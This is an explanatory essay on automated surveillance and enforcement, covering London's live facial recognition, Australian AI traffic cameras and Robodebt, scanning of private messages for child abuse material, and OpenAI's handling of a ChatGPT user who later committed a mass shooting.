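*The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) criticises the Met for not disclosing the full cost of its deployments. Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, opposes the current expansion, but its supporters need this figure too. Without it, nobody outside the force can work out what an arrest costs or whether ordinary detective work would find the same people for less.

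### Race and false alerts

Eight of the 10 people the Met's system falsely flagged were black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Big Brother Watch called this disturbing. The Met replied that the sample was very small and that the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Although there were only 10 false alerts, the racial disparity among them is probably too large to be due to chance. If 40 per cent of the people who passed the cameras were black and the system was equally likely to misidentify anyone, eight or more of the 10 false alerts would involve black people only about once in 80 times. That chance would reach one in 20, the usual cut-off for significance, if about half of the passers-by were black. At the 2021 census 13.5 per cent of Londoners were black. The share passing the cameras was probably higher, since London Assembly's *Zoë Garbett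 AM urges immediate pause* (2026) cites research that over half of deployments took place in areas with more black residents than the city's average, but half of everyone scanned seems unlikely.

Biased software is one possible cause. The National Physical Laboratory found no significant racial difference at a threshold of 0.6, but at 0.58 and 0.56 black people had significantly more false matches than white or Asian people. In Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*, the surveillance researcher Pete Fussey argues that these results do not support the Met's claim that its system is free of bias. The Met now uses a stricter threshold than any of these, which reduces errors for everybody but leaves so few that a test could easily miss a real racial difference.

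The watchlist could produce the disparity even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. A false match occurs when a passer-by looks like someone on the list, so if black people are overrepresented there, a black passer-by has more potential false matches. An investigator at Big Brother Watch told South West Londoner that the list disproportionately targets ethnic minorities. The Met attributes imbalances in its alerts to deploying in crime hotspots.

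### The 2026 court ruling

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the policy the Met adopted in September 2024. The European Convention on Human Rights allows the police to interfere with privacy, free expression and assembly only under rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. Thompson and Carlo argued that the policy left officers too free to decide where to use the cameras.

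In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition because its policies did not make clear who could be on a watchlist or where the cameras could go. The Metropolitan Police's policy allows three uses: looking for people in crime hotspots or places where missing persons are likely to be, protecting major events and critical infrastructure, and acting on specific intelligence that somebody on the watchlist will be at a location. A crime hotspot is an area 300 to 500 metres across whose crime rate, or rise in crime, is in the top quarter for its police district.

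An expert for the claimants estimated that hotspots and the routes into them covered 85 per cent of the Met's territory, or 62 per cent when he counted only roads and paths. The Met replied that it could place cameras in hotspots on only 7.6 per cent of London. Holgate and Farbey refused to admit the expert's reports. They reasoned that the percentage does not show whether the policy is lawful, because a rule can be clear or arbitrary whatever the size of the area it covers.

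On 21 April 2026 the judges dismissed the claim. They found that the rules on why, where and against whom the Met may use the cameras limit one another, and that a senior officer must also judge each deployment to be proportionate. They saw no reason to depart from the Court of Appeal's view that scanning a face is less intrusive than bugging or taking DNA.

The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, welcomed the ruling and said that the technology works. The judges had not considered whether it does, and said that its merits were not their concern. The claimants had not asked them to decide whether scanning millions of people is a proportionate way to find a few thousand. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) points out that this narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. The judges also noticed that the Met appeared to have reused watchlists in different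 places, which might suggest that it does not always tailor them to the location. They reached no conclusion on this because the claimants had not properly raised it.

### British plans and European limits

Britain has no specific law on live facial recognition, and the police rely on general powers, data protection law and their own policies. On 4 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises independent testing for bias, a legal code of practice and a watchdog that could seek an injunction against a force that breaks the rules. The law would allow facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". That is a weak test, since wanted people could be present at almost any large railway station.

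The Police Reform Bill had not reached Parliament by 17 November. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees police use of these technologies and supports the plan, but in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asks how the law will define necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog will have enough resources. Police use of facial recognition is expanding in the meantime. The government has paid £11 million to triple the number of camera vans in England and Wales, and SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the Met plans fixed cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026.

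Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned police from using real-time biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must first pass a law permitting such use. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, though in an emergency police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours.

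The Met approves its own deployments, and its watchlists can include people it suspects of theft, which is not on the EU AI Act's list of crimes. The Act also limits each search to specifically targeted individuals, which would be hard to reconcile with a routine list of 15,000 people.

The Act separately bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The word "solely" leaves a large gap, because a system that adds one relevant fact to a profile may fall outside the ban. Even so, the Act restricts prediction from profiles more than the recognition of suspects, which it permits under strict conditions.

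### People who are on no list

Face recognition is already accurate enough to find a few dangerous people in a large country, if the police know who they are. If the police had photographs of all 300 dangerous people in a population of 300 million, one scan of the whole population would flag about 270 of them and, at the Met's false alert rate per comparison, fewer than 20 innocent people. This assumes that false matches rise in proportion to the length of the watchlist, as the laboratory results suggest.

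But someone has to compile the watchlist, and a first-time attacker who has kept his plans to himself will not be on it. More cameras or a better algorithm would not change that. The Met's watchlists can already include people whom officers have reasonable grounds to suspect are about to commit an offence. An alert confirms who such a person is, but the suspicion is only as reliable as the evidence for listing them.

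## Automatic penalties in Australia

A system that detects an act doesn't need a watchlist, so it can catch people the authorities have never heard of. Several Australian states use AI cameras to penalise drivers who hold a phone or do not wear a seat belt properly. From 2015 to 2019 the federal government also ran Robodebt, an automatic system that claimed back welfare payments from people whose earnings seemed too high. Both systems issued hundreds of thousands of demands for money. Use of the cameras is still spreading. Robodebt proved unlawful and has cost the government more than 2.4 billion Australian dollars.

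### From photograph to fine

Queensland's cameras photograph the number plate and front seats of every passing vehicle, according to the Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*. Software then looks for signs of an offence and discards the images that show none. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the remaining steps. An employee of the company that runs the cameras checks each flagged image, which software has cropped to hide irrelevant details. If the employee thinks it shows an offence, two officials at the Queensland Revenue Office decide whether to issue a fine. Drivers can contest the fine in court. *Harnessing AI*, a law article on the state's seat belt cameras, gives the penalty as $1,251 and four demerit points. Drivers who collect too many points lose their licences.

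The Audit Office's figures for 2024 show how few of the software's assessments ended in a fine:

| Stage | Number | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | |
| Reviews by the company's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviews by officials | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines, including some later withdrawn | 114,000 | 83% |

An assessment is not the same as a driver, because the software can check one photograph for both a phone and a seat belt.

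About one in 24 of the software's flags led to a fine. If the software had issued fines by itself, it would have issued nearly 2.6 million fines that human reviewers rejected, in a state of fewer than six million people. The low precision is partly deliberate. The Audit Office says that sending many images to the company's staff lets them check more of the software's judgements while its accuracy improves.

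If every rejected flag was a mistake, the software's false positive rate was about 1.2 per cent. At that rate, a search for rare plotters would produce far more false flags than correct ones. The rate is workable for the cameras because driving offences are far more common, with about one fine for every 1,800 assessments, and because a reviewer can usually tell from the image whether a flag is correct. At ten seconds an image, checking 2.7 million images would occupy four or five full-time staff for a year, while checking all 208 million assessments by eye would occupy about 340.

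The reviewers miss some mistakes. CarExpert's *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong* describes a driver who was fined $1,161 for having a phone on his lap, although both photographs showed it in a windscreen mount. Pearls and Irritations' *Monday mornings in Court Seven* (2024), an opinion piece, says many images are too blurred to show the seatbelt, especially on the passenger's side in bright sunshine.

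The Audit Office found useful safeguards, including weekly audits of the software's results. But the transport department had not completed the full ethical risk assessment that state policy had required for a year. The figures leave out any offences the software missed.

### Appeals and passengers

Western Australia began issuing fines from its AI cameras in October 2025. The WA Government's *Safety cameras* says that at least two people independently review each flagged image. The cameras also detect speeding. Cedar News' *AI traffic cameras fine 300,000 WA drivers in first year* (2026) reports that the state, which has about three million people, fined 300,000 drivers in 12 months.

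More than 53,000 of the fines in the first six months were for seat belts. Drivers appealed against 3,381 of these, and the transport department withdrew about 60 per cent of those appealed, according to Bunch, in *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal*. The road safety minister, Reece Whitby, pointed out that the withdrawn fines were less than 4 per cent of all seat belt fines and concluded that the vast majority were accurate.

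The appeals cannot establish how many fines were wrong, because about 94 per cent of the fines drew no appeal and some of those may also have been wrong. Correct fines are also sometimes withdrawn. In WAtoday's *More AI Cameras on the Way as 53,000 Drivers Fined* (2026), the state's premier, Roger Cook, says fines were withdrawn because drivers had received several before the first notice reached them. The department says 99 per cent of fines were correct. An outside expert could test this by re-examining a random sample, including fines that nobody appealed.

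Many complaints concern passengers. A photograph of a passenger's misplaced belt cannot show whether the driver knew about it. In the Albany Advertiser's *Drivers lose licences after AI road safety cameras detect passengers*, one mother says she lost 16 demerit points and more than $1,000 because her daughter had a belt under her arm twice in two days. McArthur (2026) reports in *Man wins seatbelt fine court battle as AI traffic cameras face scrutiny* that a Queensland magistrate dismissed a fine against a driver whose passenger had moved his belt during the trip.

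Even a clear photograph of the driver may be open to dispute. QLS Proctor's *Motorist wins court challenge over mobile phone infringement* (2022) describes a man whom a camera photographed holding what looked like an iPhone. He argued that it was a portable music player, and the magistrate found him not guilty.

### Effects on behaviour and crashes

Drivers seem to change their habits. In New South Wales, cameras caught one driver in 1,200 using a phone illegally in 2025, compared with as many as one in 400 when enforcement began, according to Shepparton News. Western Australia's cameras detected 114,000 seat belt offences during an eight-month trial without fines, and the state then issued 53,000 fines in six months. That is a monthly fall of about 38 per cent, though part of it may be because the first figure counts detections and the second counts fines. WAtoday describes the first figure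 as more than double the second, which does not account for the different periods.

Fewer offences should mean fewer deaths, since one in five people who died in crashes on Western Australian roads over five years was not wearing a seat belt. But a fall in offences is not itself evidence of fewer injuries. The New South Wales estimate in carsales, that roughly 100 fatal and serious injuries would be prevented, was a forecast from before the state began issuing fines.

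The controlled research is mostly about speed cameras. A 2010 Cochrane review of 35 studies found 8 to 49 per cent fewer crashes near cameras, and 11 to 44 per cent fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. The ranges are wide because the studies varied in quality. None was a randomised trial. As in Croydon, some of the improvement might have happened without cameras, because authorities often put them in the worst places. The results also apply only partly to seat belts, which help people survive a crash but do little to prevent one.

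### How Robodebt created false debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office's records covered much longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt divided the recorded income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported to the welfare agency. If the averaged income was higher, the system calculated a debt.

Suppose, with simplified rules, that the full benefit is $550 a fortnight and that each dollar earned above $150 reduces it by 50 cents. A casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. For the other 13 she has no work and correctly receives the full $550. Her income for the year is $26,000, which averages out at $1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights. The system therefore calculates:

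overpayment per fortnight = 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $425

debt = 13 × $425 = $5,525

She owes nothing. The calculation would have been right if she had earned the same amount every fortnight, but people on benefits often have irregular work. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford adds in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially likely to be misjudged because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. A more sophisticated program could not have corrected the calculation with the same data, because many different patterns of fortnightly earnings add up to $26,000.

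Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each.

Officials had used tax records before, but they treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate and could ask the employer for details. Robodebt removed most of that work by asking recipients to confirm or correct the income figure themselves, sometimes for a period several years earlier. If they did not reply or could not find their payslips, the system used the average. This shifted the burden of proof from the government to the recipient, who might have no way to disprove the debt if a former employer had closed. In Queensland, by contrast, human reviewers reject about 96 per cent of the camera software's flags before any driver has to answer them.

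### The Royal Commission and the settlements

In 2020, the government reduced to zero all debts based on averaging. A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. Prime Minister Albanese quoted the Commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

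Several institutions could have stopped the scheme earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging and that oversight agencies held several inquiries, yet the scheme continued until 2019. A ruling could cancel one person's debt while the system kept sending the same kind of demand to other people. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined why government lawyers, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner had not ended it.

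In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a settlement of $548.5 million, in addition to an earlier one of $112 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people will share $475 million of the new settlement, an average of $3,800 each. The earlier settlement did not reflect information that the Royal Commission later uncovered. In September parliament passed the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (OPAX, 2026), which stops the compensation from reducing anyone's benefits.

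### Why the cameras held up better

A road camera photographs the alleged offence, the rule is short, and the driver can look at the picture and dispute it. Robodebt, by contrast, inferred an offence from data that could not show whether one had happened, then left the accused to find the missing evidence. Cameras have a similar problem when the photograph lacks a relevant fact, such as what the driver knew about a passenger's belt.

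Robodebt matched records and divided numbers without AI, so it is poor evidence of how accurate an AI system would be. A language model could read payslips and write to employers, which might make individual checks cheap enough to keep. But if the government gave it only annual totals, it would be guessing, as Robodebt did. Its guesses could also be harder to challenge. A lawyer could redo Robodebt's arithmetic and show the mistake, but may not be able to recalculate a risk score from a complex model.

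Whatever software an agency uses, the law should require it to prove its claim before collecting money, and should not treat a person's silence as proof. The agency also needs a way to suspend a method when appeals keep exposing the same error, because correcting cases one at a time cannot keep up with a system that makes the error thousands of times a week.

### Whether perfect enforcement is desirable

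Ross Taylor, a grandfather in Perth who campaigns against the seat belt fines, would object to the cameras even if they made no mistakes. He told 6PR's *‘Robodebt on wheels’* (2026) that police used to educate people, whereas the cameras penalise passengers for "very human things" such as handing a dummy to a baby. He estimates in WAtoday that nine out of ten people caught in the trial were wearing belts and had only let the sash slip. That is a campaigner's figure, but a roadside officer could well have let many of them off with a warning.

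Taylor's complaint fits a broader argument that legislators assume most offences will go unpunished when they write laws. They may set a fine high because the police catch so few people. If one offence in 200 leads to a fine of $1,251, the average cost per offence is about $6. If cameras raise the chance to one in ten, the average rises to $125, although legislators haven't voted for a harsher law. A fine of about $63 would then keep the average at $6. Western Australia's seat belt fine is about $550, and ABC News reports Taylor's objection that the fine for speeding by up to 29 kilometres an hour over the limit is only $400.

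Frequent fines also do not deter a driver until the notice arrives. A police officer who stops a car corrects the driver's behaviour on the spot, but a driver who passes the same camera every morning can lose their licence before learning of the first offence.

Gaps in enforcement are also valuable when the law itself is wrong. Queensland's parliament did not legalise sex between men until 1990. If the police had been able to detect and punish every offence before then, gay men would have found it much harder to live together, meet openly and persuade others that the law should change. This argument is weak for seat belt laws, which plainly save lives, but it matters for any monitoring system that could later enforce other laws.

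The main reply is that officers do not show leniency equally. A 2020 Stanford University analysis of nearly 100 million American traffic stops found that Black drivers made up a smaller share of those stopped after dark, when officers find it harder to see who is driving. This suggests that race influenced whom officers stopped in daylight. A camera photographs every car that passes, so enforcement with less discretion may be fairer to people whom the police already stop too often.

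Officials still have some discretion when cameras enforce the law, since they decide where to put the cameras and which fines to withdraw. Appeals favour people with time and confidence. Taylor spent more than an hour on hold trying to contest his daughter's fine, which many people could not do. A flat fine also hurts a poor driver more than a rich one.

Legislators can write leniency into the rules so that it applies to everyone. Western Australia sent caution notices instead of fines for phone and seat belt offences during the first six months of its new cameras on the Mitchell Freeway, until 1 December 2026. It could make leniency permanent, without reducing what the cameras detect, by giving each driver one warning and issuing no second fine until the first notice has had time to arrive.

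The case for leaving gaps in enforcement is much weaker for the attacks that worry Bostrom, because nobody benefits when a few mass murderers go undetected. But monitoring close enough to catch them would also record every driver whose seat belt has slipped.

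## Scanning private messages for child abuse material

Several large technology companies already check private messages for images of child sexual abuse. Unlike road cameras, which photograph people in public, this software searches places people expect to be private, and a mistaken flag can start a criminal investigation. The European Union has debated since 2022 whether to require the scanning, permit it or limit it to suspects.

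### Three detection tasks

The easiest task is to recognise an image that somebody has already identified as abuse. Software turns each image into a hash, a string of numbers that serves as a fingerprint, and looks for it on a list of hashes of known abuse images. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel. Tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA give similar-looking images similar hashes, so they can still recognise a picture after someone has resized it.

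One of the main lists belongs to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American charity. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review an image at least three times before adding its hash, and by the end of 2025 it had shared 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies.

Companies use classifiers to detect pictures that are not on a list because nobody has found them yet. These programs learn from examples and estimate whether a new image shows abuse. They have to assess a person's age and distinguish criminal images from family photographs of children in the bath.

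Grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them, is even harder to detect. The software has to infer from text who is an adult and what that person intends, and two teenagers flirting may use the same words as a predator.

The Google and Yubo figures below come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). The other two appeared in the Commission's 2022 impact assessment for its scanning law.

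| Task | Share of flags that were wrong | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Known images | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Google's reviewers, 2024 |
| New images | 0.1%, on a test set | Thorn, a charity that develops the software |
| New images and grooming together | 13% | Moderators at Yubo, a social app, 2024 |
| Grooming | 12% | Microsoft |

All these figures come from organisations that build or run the software, and they count only wrong flags, not missed abuse. Meta reported a wrong-flag rate of 0.12 per cent for 2024, based on the items it restored after users appealed. Users appealed against only about 5 per cent of Meta's decisions, so the rate leaves out mistakes that nobody contested, as Western Australia's appeals do.

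Hash matching rarely matches two unrelated pictures. Hany Farid, who helped develop PhotoDNA, has put the chance at about one in 50 billion. At that rate, Microsoft would expect less than one false match in the 9.6 billion items it scanned in 2024. Most errors that companies find probably have other causes, such as a legal picture on the list.

Thorn's figure for new images may not hold outside its test, because the share of correct flags depends on how common abuse images are. Suppose half the images in the test set showed abuse. Thorn's software found 80 per cent of those, and only one flag in a thousand was wrong, so it must have flagged about 0.08 per cent of the innocent images. Microsoft identified about one item in 370,000 as abuse material in 2024. If new abuse images were equally rare and the software made errors at the same rate, only about one flag in 370 would be correct.

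### Encryption and scanning on the phone

End-to-end encryption prevents a company from checking messages on its servers, because only the sender's and receiver's devices hold the keys to decrypt the messages. WhatsApp and Signal use it, and Meta began making it the default on Messenger in December 2023. Meta identified 3.6 million abuse items among EU users in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2024. Encryption probably explains much of the drop, although Meta's methods or its users' behaviour may also have changed.

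The company can still act on complaints from users and on anything left unencrypted, such as profile pictures. To search every message, it would have to abandon end-to-end encryption or use client-side scanning, which checks the content on the user's device before it is encrypted. The message would still travel encrypted, but the scanner would report matches to someone else, so the sender and receiver would no longer be the only ones who could learn what was in it.

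Users could evade even client-side scanning by putting a picture in an encrypted file before attaching it, or by installing an app that has no scanner. Governments could ban such apps, but the source code for several encrypted messengers is public, so anyone can build a copy. Scanning can still catch many offenders who don't take these precautions, but people planning a massacre would have a strong reason to take them. Bostrom's freedom tag gets around the problem by filming the screen, which is possible only because the wearer does not control the camera.

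### Apple's threshold

In August 2021 Apple announced the best-known design for client-side scanning. It covered photographs that iPhone users were about to upload to iCloud, Apple's online storage service. The phone would calculate a hash of each photograph and compare it with a disguised list of known abuse images, using a cryptographic method that hid the result from the phone. It would then attach to the photograph an encrypted voucher containing the result and a small copy of the picture.

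Apple could not open any of the vouchers until an account had about 30 matches. It could then open only those for the matching photographs. An employee would look at the small copies and, if they showed abuse, close the account and report the user to NCMEC.

The threshold protects innocent people because one accidental match is fairly likely in a large collection, but many are not. Suppose a user has n photographs, each with an independent chance f of a false match. If n × f is small, the chance of at least t false matches is roughly:

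(n × f)ᵗ / t!

Here t! means t × (t − 1) × … × 1. With 10,000 photographs and a false match rate of one in a million, n × f is 0.01. The results for different thresholds are:

| Matches needed | Chance of revealing an innocent account | Innocent accounts revealed out of a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 6 million | 165 |
| 4 | 1 in 2.4 billion | fewer than 1 |
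| 30 | less than 1 in 10⁹² | 0 |

Four matches would therefore be enough if errors were independent, but Apple chose 30 to leave a wide margin. It had found only three false matches in a test of 100 million photographs, but assumed a false-match rate of one in a million and very large photo libraries. It promised that the chance of wrongly flagging an account would be below one in a trillion per year. With this threshold, someone with 29 known abuse images would not be flagged.

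But photographs in one person's collection are not independent. Parents may take 30 nearly identical pictures of a baby in a paddling pool, and whatever makes one resemble a listed image may make the others resemble it too. In an extreme case, the 10,000 photographs consist of 333 groups of 30, and either every picture in a group matches or none does. The false match rate per photograph is still one in a million, but the chance of reaching 30 matches rises to about one in 3,000. Among a billion such accounts, about 333,000 innocent people would reach 30 matches. Apple could have counted each set of near-duplicates as a single match, which would remove the most obvious cause of linked errors but not every cause.

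People can also cause errors deliberately. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted Apple's hashing software from an iPhone and made harmless pictures with the same hashes as unrelated ones. Someone who knew the hash of a listed image could make 30 harmless pictures that matched it and send them to an enemy whose phone saved them automatically. Apple planned to run a second, secret hash on its servers before the human review, so this attack would probably not have led to an arrest. Sending real abuse images would be more dangerous, because they would match both hashes and the reviewer would correctly confirm them.

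Apple paused the plan in September 2021 after security researchers and civil liberties groups protested, and dropped it in December 2022. It had promised to refuse any government demand to search for other material. But in 2023 its director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, wrote that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

### The reports and the police

American law requires companies to report any child abuse material they become aware of, but does not require them to look for it. The reports go to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which received 21.3 million in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files. About 99 per cent came from companies. NCMEC passes the reports to police around the world, and 77 per cent concerned users outside the United States.

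Chatbot companies also make reports. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 for January to June 2026, up 69 per cent from 75,027 in the same months of 2025. One user or image can lead to several reports, so these are not counts of offenders. OpenAI also monitors conversations for threats of violence, for which there is no list of known images to match.

Many reports are of little use to the police. In 2025, Amazon sent 1.1 million reports of possible abuse images in AI training data, without any information that could help find an offender or a victim. More than 10 per cent of all company reports lacked the information to establish where the offence took place. But NCMEC marked over 53,000 reports as needing urgent police attention, including cases where a child was in immediate danger.

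Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, according to a 2025 press release by the BKA, the interior ministry (BMI) and the federal commissioner on child abuse (UBSKM). Only 106,353 were relevant under German criminal law, so 48 per cent were not. That share is not the software's error rate, since a picture can break American law or a company's rules and still be legal in Germany.

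According to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, BKA president Holger Münch said that the agency passed cases to state authorities about 16,000 times and that 75 per cent of leads currently result in a suspect being identified. These results are useful to the police, but heise online describes the BKA's staff as already overwhelmed. *KI treibt Jugendporno-Fallzahlen auf Rekordhöhe* (Patzig, July 2026) reported that investigators were reaching their limits as AI drove cases involving sexual images of teenagers to a record high.

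Sorting the reports is probably the smaller part of the work. If each report took ten minutes, about 20 full-time staff could sort all the reports Germany receives in a year. If each of the 16,000 cases then took 40 hours of searching homes and examining devices, the police would need more than 350 investigators. Better software could considerably reduce the number of staff needed for sorting, but police would still have to search the homes themselves.

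American police have a similar problem. A 2024 Stanford Internet Observatory study of the CyberTipline drew on interviews with 66 people, including police officers and staff at NCMEC and technology companies. It found that officers often could not tell which reports would lead them to a child in danger. Estimates of the share of reports that led to an arrest ranged from 5 to 8 per cent.

Automated scanning can add to the work of the police. In 2021 a federal appeals court covering the western United States ruled that police needed a warrant to open files that Google's software had matched but no Google employee had viewed. If a company saves money by skipping human review, police may therefore have to get a warrant for each report.

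### A father in San Francisco

In February 2021 a nurse asked a father in San Francisco for photographs of his toddler's swollen genitals for a doctor to review before a video consultation. His phone automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers. Two days later Google closed his account for possible child abuse. Kashmir Hill of the New York Times, who reported the case in 2022, called him Mark to protect his identity.

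Google's classifier had flagged the pictures, which were new and so could not have been on a hash list. Mark explained the medical reason in an appeal, but Google refused to restore the account. He lost his email, contacts, family photographs and, because Google was also his mobile network, his phone number.

Google also reported him, and the San Francisco police obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and files. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred, but could not tell him because his phone number and email no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December 2021, ten months after he took the photographs. He sent Google the police report clearing him, but it still refused to restore his account. He considered suing, but decided it was not worth the likely cost of $7,000.

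Google said it stood by its decision. A second look at the photographs could not have cleared Mark, because they looked suspicious and the innocent explanation was in his messages to the doctor. The police could read those messages, but they had to search much of his private life to do so.

Police sometimes keep data about people they have cleared. In 2022 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported that 471 of the 4,192 NCMEC referrals that Irish police received in 2020 were false positives, and that the police had kept data about the people concerned.

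### Child protection and the growing list

Child-protection groups argue that scanning only the messages of known suspects comes too late, because the scans then cannot give the police their first clue. Young children rarely report abuse, and the people who exchange the images have no reason to. In 2025 the CyberTipline received about 5,700 reports directly from victims, compared with 21.2 million from companies.

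Scanning can also help people whose abuse ended long ago. NCMEC has seen images of one child more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Hash matching can stop further copies without anyone viewing them again. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, says that matching known images is effective and preserves privacy.

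The evidence on what happens when scanning stops is mixed. In December 2020 EU privacy rules began to cover messaging services, which removed the legal basis for voluntary scanning. According to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, reports about EU countries fell by about 58 per cent until a temporary exemption restored that legal basis. But *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) found that the exemption's lapse in April 2026 made no difference, and that the BKA still received more than 10,000 reports a month.

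That does not prove scanning messages is useless. Some companies may have kept scanning despite the legal risk, and the exemption never covered public posts, which also produce reports. A fall in reports also does not measure how many children went without help, since so many reports lead to no result.

The best-known case against client-side scanning is *Bugs in Our Pockets*, a 2021 paper by 14 cryptographers and security researchers, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of public-key cryptography. The researchers argue that scanning amounts to bulk interception carried out on everyone's devices. Police normally need a reason to search a particular person's phone, but the scanner would search every phone all the time. It would also give criminals and hostile states new software to attack.

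Their most serious worry is that the list of forbidden content will grow. A hash does not reveal what picture it came from, so users cannot check whether a list contains only hashes of child abuse material. The same scanner could detect a protest poster if the poster's hash were on the list. Apple tried to limit this risk by using only hashes that at least two child-safety organisations under different governments had supplied. This would have stopped one government from secretly adding a poster, but it would not have prevented a law requiring Apple to use another list.

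A British court has already ordered a company to use a filter for child abuse images for another purpose. The telephone company BT built the filter, called Cleanfeed, to block web pages that contained such images. In 2011 film studios persuaded the High Court to order BT to use the same technology against Newzbin2, a website for pirated films. The court acted openly and under existing law, but BT could hardly argue that blocking the site was impractical when the filter already existed.

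### The European dispute at the end of 2026

The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have allowed authorities to order companies to scan private messages, including those on encrypted services. The Council, which represents national governments, dropped mandatory orders in 2025 and wants to permanently allow voluntary scanning. The European Parliament wants mandatory orders, but only against specific suspects and with a judge's approval. Parliament's version would therefore reach far fewer people than the Council's, which would let a company scan all its users' messages.

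In March 2026 Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the temporary exemption, as eucrim's *CSAM Regulation* reports, and it lapsed in April. In July the EU adopted a new exemption that lasts until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted apps, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

Governments also disagree about what companies should look for. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* describes a German diplomatic cable from November, according to which at least nine countries wanted to permit all three detection tasks. France and Hungary treated grooming as a red line. Parliament wanted to allow scanning only for known images. This would exclude the two least accurate methods but also miss images of recent abuse that nobody has catalogued yet.

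By late November the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out. A document from the Council of the EU contains wording against any obligation to decrypt messages. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) describes a leaked proposal by Ireland, which was chairing the Council, to remove the explicit protection for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could let companies introduce client-side scanning. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

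The seventh round of talks ended without agreement on 8 December. In *Chat Control 2.0 Talks End Without Deal* (2026), Breyer says that governments rejected Parliament's offer to leave the temporary exemption in place until 2028 and pass the uncontroversial parts of the law now, including measures to make apps safer for children. Companies may therefore continue to scan unencrypted messages from people who are not under suspicion until April 2028, but no EU law requires them to scan anyone's messages.

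## Reports to the police about chatbot users

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user whose conversations described gun violence, but did not report her to the police. Eight months later, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A company that monitors its users for planned violence has to predict what they intend, because software cannot check for it against a list, as it can for known abuse images.

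### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and employees reviewed it to decide whether to ban the user or report her. Mother Jones (2026) reports that staff debated the case until company leaders decided that it did not show a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI later said that it has to weigh the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. According to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026), the victims' families and the province allege that two employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

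She kept using ChatGPT after the ban through a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed this account, and the company found it only after her name became public. She seems to have used it for months. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI said she complained about updates to ChatGPT from the autumn of 2025, when her first account was already closed.

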